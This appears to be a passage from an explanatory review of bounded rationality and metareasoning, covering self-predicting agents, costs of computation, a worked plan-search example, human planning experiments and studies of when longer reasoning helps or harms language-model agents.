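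Under further assumptions, Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents of this kind converge to optimal long-term planning. Roughly, an agent that plans k steps ahead learns to predict that it will plan k steps ahead in future, so its present plan effectively covers 2k steps, and so on. They also show that an agent's beliefs about itself can prevent this. If an agent takes any departure from its usual behaviour as evidence that it lives in a low-reward universe, it never departs and never learns otherwise. For any deterministic policy and any environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy look best.

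To predict itself accurately, an agent must give some weight to the true universe. This is hard because the true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its predictions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a predictor that uses randomization to avoid paradoxes and whose answers remain consistent even when the agents it predicts consult it. But the resulting agents are incomputable, and they can predict one another consistently only if they all consult the same predictor.

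They add that further reasoning would be redundant for the ideal agent, since its predictions are already perfect given its evidence. Thinking therefore has no value for this agent, as was true of the logically omniscient agent. The theory models the agent's behaviour as part of the world, but not the effort of computing that behaviour.

### Keeping the results of earlier work

The basic quantity in Peter Sunehag's *From Grind to Grasp* is *least work*, the smallest amount of computation a system needs to reach a given level of performance, starting from what it has stored and receiving at most a given amount of extra information. A system's *grasp* of a task is the set of performance levels it can reach with each amount of work.

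On this view, what an agent knows depends on the time and tools it has for computing. Someone who understands square roots knows the 10,000th digit of √2 if she has a minute and a laptop, but not if she has only a minute and a pencil. A logically omniscient agent would know the digit in both cases.

Extra information can reduce the computation a system needs. If exactly one 40-bit string solves a problem and the system tests the candidates in turn, it may need about 10¹² tests. If it knows the first 20 bits, it needs at most about a million.

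Stored results can also replace work, and Sunehag calls them *work-reducing information*. One of his examples is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it differs from its right-hand neighbour and 0 if the two are equal. Finding the value of one cell after 1,024 steps by direct simulation takes 524,800 updates. But whenever the number of steps is a power of two, the result depends only on the starting values of the cell itself and the cell that many places to its right. A program that uses this shortcut takes roughly a thousand steps to read along the row and compare the two values.

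An agent that predicts with the shortcut can plan much further ahead in the same time. But the shortcut is a few lines long, and the rule it replaces is at least as short, so a prior that favours short descriptions cannot represent the difference between having the shortcut and not having it.

Finding the shortcut also takes computation, which Sunehag counts separately as *acquisition depth*. If the search takes 100 million steps and each use saves about 524,000, the agent must use the shortcut about 190 times to save as many steps as the search took. An agent with limited computation should therefore consider which problems it will meet later, as well as the current one.

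He also gives a method for finding such routines. It tries every program up to a certain length on a set of training tasks, running each alongside an exhaustive search that is certain to finish, and keeps the program with the lowest total work. On those tasks, the chosen program never takes more total work than the exhaustive search alone. But there are about two billion programs of up to 30 bits to try, and the chosen one is not guaranteed to help with later tasks.

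Sunehag counts all of the agent's thinking, including the work of reading observations, choosing computations and updating beliefs, but the count depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. For example, a table of chess endgames could be treated as part of the player's stored state or as an outside resource. Orseau and Ring avoid this choice by letting the world determine what happens to the agent, but they give no comparable measure of the work an agent saves.

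### Definitions before algorithms

A designer could object that theories meant for limited agents have produced some of the least practical reasoners in the field. A logical inductor needs more than polynomial time, and the agents that predict themselves are incomputable. Orseau and Ring's definition requires finding the best of 2ˡ initial programs. The planning methods from this work, such as the one-step planner and the search for routines, either need a predictor supplied from outside or try every short program.

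The usual reply is that researchers first have to establish what a correct answer would be. Demski and Garrabrant say that AIXI helps them understand how Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy equally well. Their best argument is the agent that takes the five-dollar bill. That agent fails because it wrongly defines what would happen if it acted differently. No approximation method can correct that definition, and a faster computer only makes the agent more certain to find the misleading proof.

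That argument applies to agents that reason about their own decisions. A tree-search program tries each move in a simulated game without predicting which one it will choose, so it takes the ten without any theory of embedded agency. The argument matters more for an agent that predicts copies of itself, rewrites its own program or decides how much of its hardware to use for thinking.

The reply is also stronger for beliefs than for plans. Logical induction and optimal estimators compare a reasoner with methods that have limited time, so a limited reasoner can in principle meet or nearly meet their standards. Orseau and Ring's formula is the closest equivalent for plans, but to apply it, a designer needs probabilities for a world that contains the designer. The designer therefore faces Emmy's problem before the agent exists.

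## Where the views disagree and what the evidence shows

An agent has to pick one of a million plans, listed in random order, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1. The agent knows this, but it can learn a particular plan's value only by evaluating it, and each evaluation subtracts 0.02 from the value it ends up with.

If evaluating a plan carried no penalty, the agent would evaluate every plan and take the best one, worth 1. With a penalty of 0.02 per evaluation, evaluating all one million plans carries a total penalty of 20,000. An anytime search does better if something interrupts it early, but after 50 evaluations its penalty is 1.00, which exceeds the 0.98 that the best plan found so far is worth on average.

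An agent that uses metareasoning compares the expected gain from each evaluation with the utility it uses up, which is 0.02 here. If the best plan so far is worth x, the next one beats it with probability 1 − x, and by (1 − x)/2 on average when it does. The expected gain is therefore (1 − x)²/2, which equals 0.02 when x is 0.8, so the agent should take the first plan above 0.8. One plan in five is above 0.8, so the agent evaluates five on average, which uses up 0.10. The plan it takes is worth 0.90 on average, leaving a net value of 0.80. One-step lookahead is optimal here because the expected gain from another evaluation only shrinks as the best plan so far improves.

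Suppose instead that the agent's program can't stop early and must fix the number of evaluations, n, in advance. The best of n plans is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so the program's average net value is n/(n + 1) − 0.02n. This is highest at n = 6, where it is 0.857 − 0.12, or about 0.74. Fixing n at 6 is bounded-optimal only on a machine that can't use the results so far to decide when to stop. On any other machine, the threshold program is also the bounded-optimal one.

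The free-energy rule picks a plan worth x with probability proportional to exp(αx). With α = 10, the chosen plan is worth 0.90 on average, the same as with the threshold. But the rejection sampler accepts a plan with probability exp(10(x − 1)), which averages one in ten over the whole list, so it evaluates ten plans on average, for a net value of 0.70.

The rules rank differently by how much information they require. The threshold rule multiplies the probability of every plan in the top fifth by five, which requires ln 5, or 1.61 nats. The exponential rule multiplies the probability of a plan worth x by about 10 · exp(−10(1 − x)). The logarithm of that factor is 2.30 − 10(1 − x), which averages 2.30 − 1.00 = 1.30 nats over the plans the rule selects.

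| Rule | Plans evaluated | Average value | Net of evaluations | Information cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate everything | 1,000,000 | 1.00 | −19,999 | 13.8 |
| Take the first plan above 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.61 |
| Evaluate six and take the best | 6 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Exponential rule, α = 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.30 |

If the agent will face the same list 100 times and can store what it finds, as in Sunehag's account of work-reducing information, it benefits from every improvement 100 times. The best threshold rises to 0.98. The agent then evaluates 50 plans on average, which subtracts 1 from its total return, and finds a plan worth 0.99. Using that plan 100 times returns 99, or 98 net, compared with 80 net if the agent searched afresh each time.

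### Whether the ideal should include the cost of thinking

Hutter and Legg leave the limits on computation out of the definition of rational action, while Horvitz, Russell and Ortega include them. They would all agree that the best plan on the list is worth 1, but they disagree about whether an agent that stops at a plan worth 0.85 has fallen short. The threshold rule and the exponential rule both average 0.90, so they can't be distinguished by closeness to the ideal, although the threshold rule's net value is 0.10 higher.

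An ideal that ignores limits on computation is a reasonable target where an agent can get near it, as in observable POMDPs, where near-optimal planning takes only quasi-polynomial time. In practice, more computation often improves results too. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, tested language-model agents that could try out alternatives in simulation before acting. With Qwen3-4B, doing this at every step raised the success rate in five of six environments. On questions that require searching Wikipedia, it rose from 49 to 97 per cent.

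However, the best way to plan can depend on how much computation planning takes, which the exact Bayesian ideal ignores. Some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments on people. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* describes a task that lets researchers observe planning. Participants choose a route across a map where the gains and losses are hidden. They pay a fee to reveal each one with a click, which stands for thinking about that place.

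In *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, Oh and Gobet (2025) review a 2022 model by Callaway and colleagues that treats human planning as a metalevel decision process. Four experiments tested the model. In the first, 95 people moved a cartoon spider across a web for 25 rounds of three moves each. Each place on the web held −10, −5, 5 or 10 points with equal probability. People could click on a place to reveal its points, but each click brought a three-second wait, and they could reveal only places next to the start or next to one they had already revealed. The researchers computed the best policy for choosing clicks by solving a metalevel process with more than four billion states.

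Participants earned 4.94 more points per round than random clicking would have, and 0.92 fewer than the best policy could have earned with the same number of clicks. Because the second comparison holds the number of clicks fixed, it measures how well participants planned. A comparison with unlimited clicking would also include the points they lost by planning less.

The best order of clicks changed with the price of a click. At high prices, the optimal policy nearly always clicked further along the route that seemed best so far. At low prices, it did so on only about 75 per cent of clicks, because an unexplored route was more likely to reveal something good enough to end the search. People showed the same tendency, as those who clicked more stuck less to the leading route (correlation −0.48). Random clicking would produce some of this correlation, since all routes are tied before the first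 click, but the correlation was still −0.35 after adjusting for this.

How people plan doesn't determine how an agent should plan, so a defender of the free ideal can accept all of this as psychology. But the optimal policy's order of clicks changed with the price of a click. This supports the earlier objection that a designer can't use the ideal alone to choose a method for a given budget.

### Which unit to count

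Russell and Subramanian measure computation by its running time, Hay and colleagues deduct utility for each computation, and Ortega and colleagues use the information cost. In the million-plan example, the threshold rule needs the fewest evaluations of the three practical rules but has the highest information cost.

The information cost still sets a lower limit on the number of draws. An agent that draws plans at random can't choose a plan more often than it draws it. If it makes N draws on average, it can therefore multiply a plan's probability by at most N, so the information cost is at most ln N. Every row of the table is consistent with this limit. For random search, Gottwald and Braun are therefore right to suggest that relative entropy measures a part of the computation that no method can avoid. But the limit can be loose, since an information cost of 1.30 nats implies at least 3.7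 draws and the rejection sampler took ten.

The unit used to measure computation also affects comparisons between language-model agents. CATTS, one of the methods Li and colleagues tested, samples five votes at each step to decide whether to run extra computation. On a set of programming problems it rarely ran any, so its use of computation looks low if we count only the extra runs. But it used 6.0 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as an agent that never ran any. Li and colleagues' own method used 2.6 times as many tokens as that agent and solved 73 per cent of the problems, compared with 61 per cent for CATTS.

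Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, measure resource use as a weighted sum of time, tokens, tool calls and files read in full, with the largest default weight on files. The choice of weights could sometimes determine which method ranks best, so they also report each quantity separately and vary the weights. Under nearly every weighting, their method had the lowest total among the methods that always succeeded, so that result hardly depends on the choice of unit.

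Researchers could test the rival units by running several planners on one machine and recording time, memory, energy, tokens and information processed. They could then fit each measure on some of the tasks and check which best predicts the planners' behavior on the rest. A single parameter such as α would be enough only if agents short of time made the same trade-offs as agents short of memory.

### Choosing computations in advance or along the way

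Hay and colleagues let the agent choose its computations, while Russell and Subramanian leave that choice to a designer. The two approaches overlap because a program chosen in advance can still react to results. On the million-plan list, reacting gains about 0.06, which is as much as three evaluations use up, so it helps only if the agent can work out the threshold for less than that or a designer supplies it. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much of the rule someone can prepare before the agent meets its problem.

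People react to what they find. In the spider experiment, they tended to stop clicking once the best route was well ahead of the next best. The optimal policy also does this, but people responded less strongly to the gap than it does.

People also changed their method to suit the map. In the second experiment, 298 people chose among four routes of five steps each. When large gains and losses could occur only on the first step, the best policy resembled checking the start of every route. When they could occur on any step, it resembled following the most promising route, and when they could occur only on the last step, it resembled following one route to its end. People's clicks shifted accordingly. In the third experiment, people could click anywhere, and they usually looked at the ends of the routes first when the largest amounts were there.

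People did not always search optimally. In the third experiment, when large amounts were equally likely everywhere, they clicked outward from places they had already revealed 92 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the optimal policy, though they lost very little by it. In the fourth experiment, 93 people planned a road trip by typing the names of cities to see hotel prices. The optimal model predicted their searches best only after the researchers added a preference for planning forwards.

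The optimal model predicted behaviour better than flexible combinations of known heuristics in seven of the eight environments tested. In the spider experiment, however, the optimal model fitted 45 people best, while versions of a simple rule, "look further along the best route", best fitted 41, so the overall result doesn't show that each person was solving a metalevel decision process. The rule also performed nearly as well as the optimal strategy in that environment, so following it was sensible.

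A model that evaluated each click as if it were the last did badly at both earning points and predicting people's behavior. This is evidence that people don't choose their thoughts by one-step lookahead, but it doesn't show how they do choose them. They may learn from practice, although the researchers could not explain how anyone learns so fast when there are billions of metalevel states. The maps were also small and had no chance events, and everything revealed stayed on the screen, so the results may not extend to planning that strains memory. For unknown environments, the model by Godara and Alemán broadly agrees with earlier findings on how people explore under mental load, but its numerical predictions still need testing.

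A designer can also use the metalevel process to prepare rules for others. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* computes the best planning heuristics for an environment in order to teach them to people.

For language models, the preparation can happen during training. Oh and Gobet describe a 2024 method by De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards a model for reasoning only as much as the question deserves. The reward for a stretch of reasoning z on a question x with correct answer y is

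log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − γ · (number of tokens in z)

Suppose the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, a benefit of ln 4, or 1.39. With a penalty of γ = 0.001 per token, the net reward is 0.89 for 500 tokens of reasoning and −0.61 for 2,000. Models trained this way learned to reason briefly on easy questions and longer on hard ones. Training requires the correct answers, but afterwards the model doesn't have to calculate the value of each step.

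Waiting to correct a poor start may be a bad strategy for these models. Oh and Gobet cite Luo and colleagues (2025), who found that performance falls by nearly 20 per cent when a model begins with poor reasoning, and that checking the work later seldom restores it. Oh and Gobet conclude that a model should assess a task before starting, but they have not tested their proposed method for doing this.

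Yin and Feng tested a method of this kind, called E3. As an example of waste, they describe an agent that is told to replace one icon on a web page and spends minutes rereading the whole project before changing two lines. E3 first estimates which files and steps a task needs. It then tries the smallest edit that could work and reads more only if a check fails. E3 succeeded on all 121 simulated edits. It cost 85 per cent less and read 92 per cent fewer files than a cautious agent that also always succeeded.

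Most of that saving does not depend on estimating the task in advance. E3 cost only 16 per cent less than an agent that fetched files as it needed them. If the cautious agent's cost is 100, E3's is 15 and the file-fetching agent's is about 18. Fetching files as needed therefore saves about 82 per cent by itself, and the initial estimate adds roughly three percentage points.

The simulator also assumes that every agent can make the edit, so it leaves out mistakes that a real model might make by reading too little. Yin and Feng therefore ran a small check with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on a real open-source library, and graded the edits with the library's own tests. There was less wasted reading than in the simulator. E3 was still the fastest and cheapest method, with about the same success rate as the others, and its one failure came from a limit on the provider's service. Yin and Feng present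 the work as a controlled study of wasted effort, not a measurement of any agent in use.

A fair comparison of the two approaches would count all the computation, including training and practice, and would change the tasks partway through. A prepared rule should do better while the tasks stay the same. We could judge when preparation is worthwhile by measuring how much worse the rule does after the change, and how quickly the computation the other agent saves makes up for its extra deliberation.

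### Whether more computation can make a decision worse

On all five views, thinking can take more time and compute than the resulting improvement is worth. Whether thinking can make the decision itself worse is a separate question. In the classical theory of metareasoning it can't, because the agent can always ignore the result and keep its original choice. The value of a computation, before subtracting the time and compute it uses, is therefore never negative. For example, an agent that keeps the best plan it has found so far on the million-plan list can't end up with a worse one by evaluating another.

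Language models often become less accurate with more reasoning. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) repeatedly prompted models to continue thinking. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 per cent as the average length of the reasoning increased from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 per cent at 15,980. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) places the turning point at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones.

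Whether longer reasoning helps also depends on the model. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Claude models became less accurate the longer they reasoned about problems with several irrelevant details, while OpenAI's o3 stayed near-perfect at every length. Qwen3-32B became more accurate with longer reasoning when the researchers controlled the length, but less accurate when they did not.

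In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where a model goes wrong. They cut off the model's reasoning after each step and forced it to answer. If an early answer was right and the final one wrong, they counted the extra reasoning as harmful. For Qwen3, this happened on 22.1 per cent of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 33.3 per cent of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Stopping at the first right answer would have raised its accuracy on GPQA from 55.8 to 77.9 per cent.

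An agent could stop there only if it already knew the answer, and the figure probably includes lucky guesses. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random ten times would choose the right one at least once 94 per cent of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that, in their tests with images, harmful reasoning was more common when the model had to write its own answer (24 per cent) than when it chose from a list (11 per cent). Guessing from a short list would produce the opposite pattern. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain all of the harm, but these results don't show how much of the gain on GPQA a practical method could recover.

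Caldarella and colleagues stopped models on the image tests as soon as the answer had stayed the same for five steps. This cut the length of the reasoning by about half, but accuracy fell from 66.5 to 64.3 per cent because some models that were wrong at that point would have corrected themselves. Reasoning also helped on average. Qwen3 scored only 37.0 per cent on GPQA without it. Further reasoning therefore corrects more answers than it spoils, though the model can't predict which will happen in a given case.

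In Li and colleagues' study, published in May 2026, simulating actions before choosing one was harmful on average in one of six environments, a crafting game called Plancraft. The agent considered up to five actions, simulated each one five times for three steps, and took the action with the highest average score. Doing this at every step lowered its success rate from 29.8 to 22.8 per cent and used six times as many tokens. Success rates rose in the other five environments, although for one of them, a fact-checking task called FEVER, the paper gives both 59.8 and 99.8 per cent as the rate with constant simulation.

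Li and colleagues argue that the classical guarantee fails because their agent can't ignore the result. It has no separate way of judging the simulations, so it always takes the option that ranks higher in them. Suppose its own choice would succeed with probability 0.30 and an alternative with probability 0.20, and that each ranks higher half the time, regardless of which is better. Following the simulations then succeeds with probability 0.25, so the computation is worth −0.05. An agent that knew the simulations were uninformative would keep its own choice, and the computation would be worth 0.

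The guarantee therefore still holds for an agent that gives each result the right weight. It concerns the reward an agent expects according to its own probabilities, so an agent that trusts a bad simulation too much will lose reward when it expects to gain it. A reasoning model is in a similar position when it gives its last answer and cannot reliably recognise that an earlier one was better.

Uncertainty is a common signal for when to compute more, but Li and colleagues found that it can point the wrong way. On FEVER, simulations helped more often when the model Llama-3.1 was uncertain, with a correlation of 0.43. For Phi-3.5, they helped less often when it was uncertain, with a correlation of −0.16. The proposed explanation is that a model may be uncertain because several actions look good, which simulations can sort out, or because it lacks information, in which case the simulations start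 from the same ignorance. If a fraction p of situations lack information, the overall correlation is roughly

β − (α + β) · p

where β and α are the strengths of the two opposite effects. If both are 0.4, the correlation is 0.16 when p is 0.3 and −0.16 when p is 0.7.

Their test only partly supports this explanation. They varied the evidence available in the Wikipedia task, where the correlation for Qwen3-4B started at −0.04. Supplying the relevant evidence raised the correlation to 0.31, as the explanation predicts. Restricting the evidence should have lowered the correlation, but it rose to 0.12.

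Their remedy, DIAL, learns when simulations help. For 50 practice episodes, it tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to simulate, and records whether the recommended action was better than the agent's own choice. It then fits a simple formula to features such as the step number and the number of available actions. Compared with six methods that used a fixed signal or budget, DIAL had the highest or joint-highest success rate in 16 of 18 combinations of model and environment. Reversing the learned formula cut success on the Wikipedia task from 95 to 58 per cent, so the direction of the signals matters.

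DIAL did not solve the problem in Plancraft, where it succeeded 23.3 per cent of the time, barely better than constant simulation and 6.5 points worse than no simulation. This may be because of how it learns. As Li and colleagues describe the procedure, DIAL uses the same three-step simulations to choose an action and to judge whether it was better than the agent's own. The chosen action has the highest simulated score by definition, so the records can't show that a simulation did harm. All three models in the study were also small, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters.

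A better test would compare complete episodes played with and without each simulation, and let the agent simulate only where doing so had improved results. If success in Plancraft returned to about 30 per cent, misplaced trust in the simulations would explain the loss. The equivalent test for reasoning models would train a judge to choose among a model's intermediate answers without seeing the correct one, and measure how much of the 22-point gap on GPQA the judge closes.
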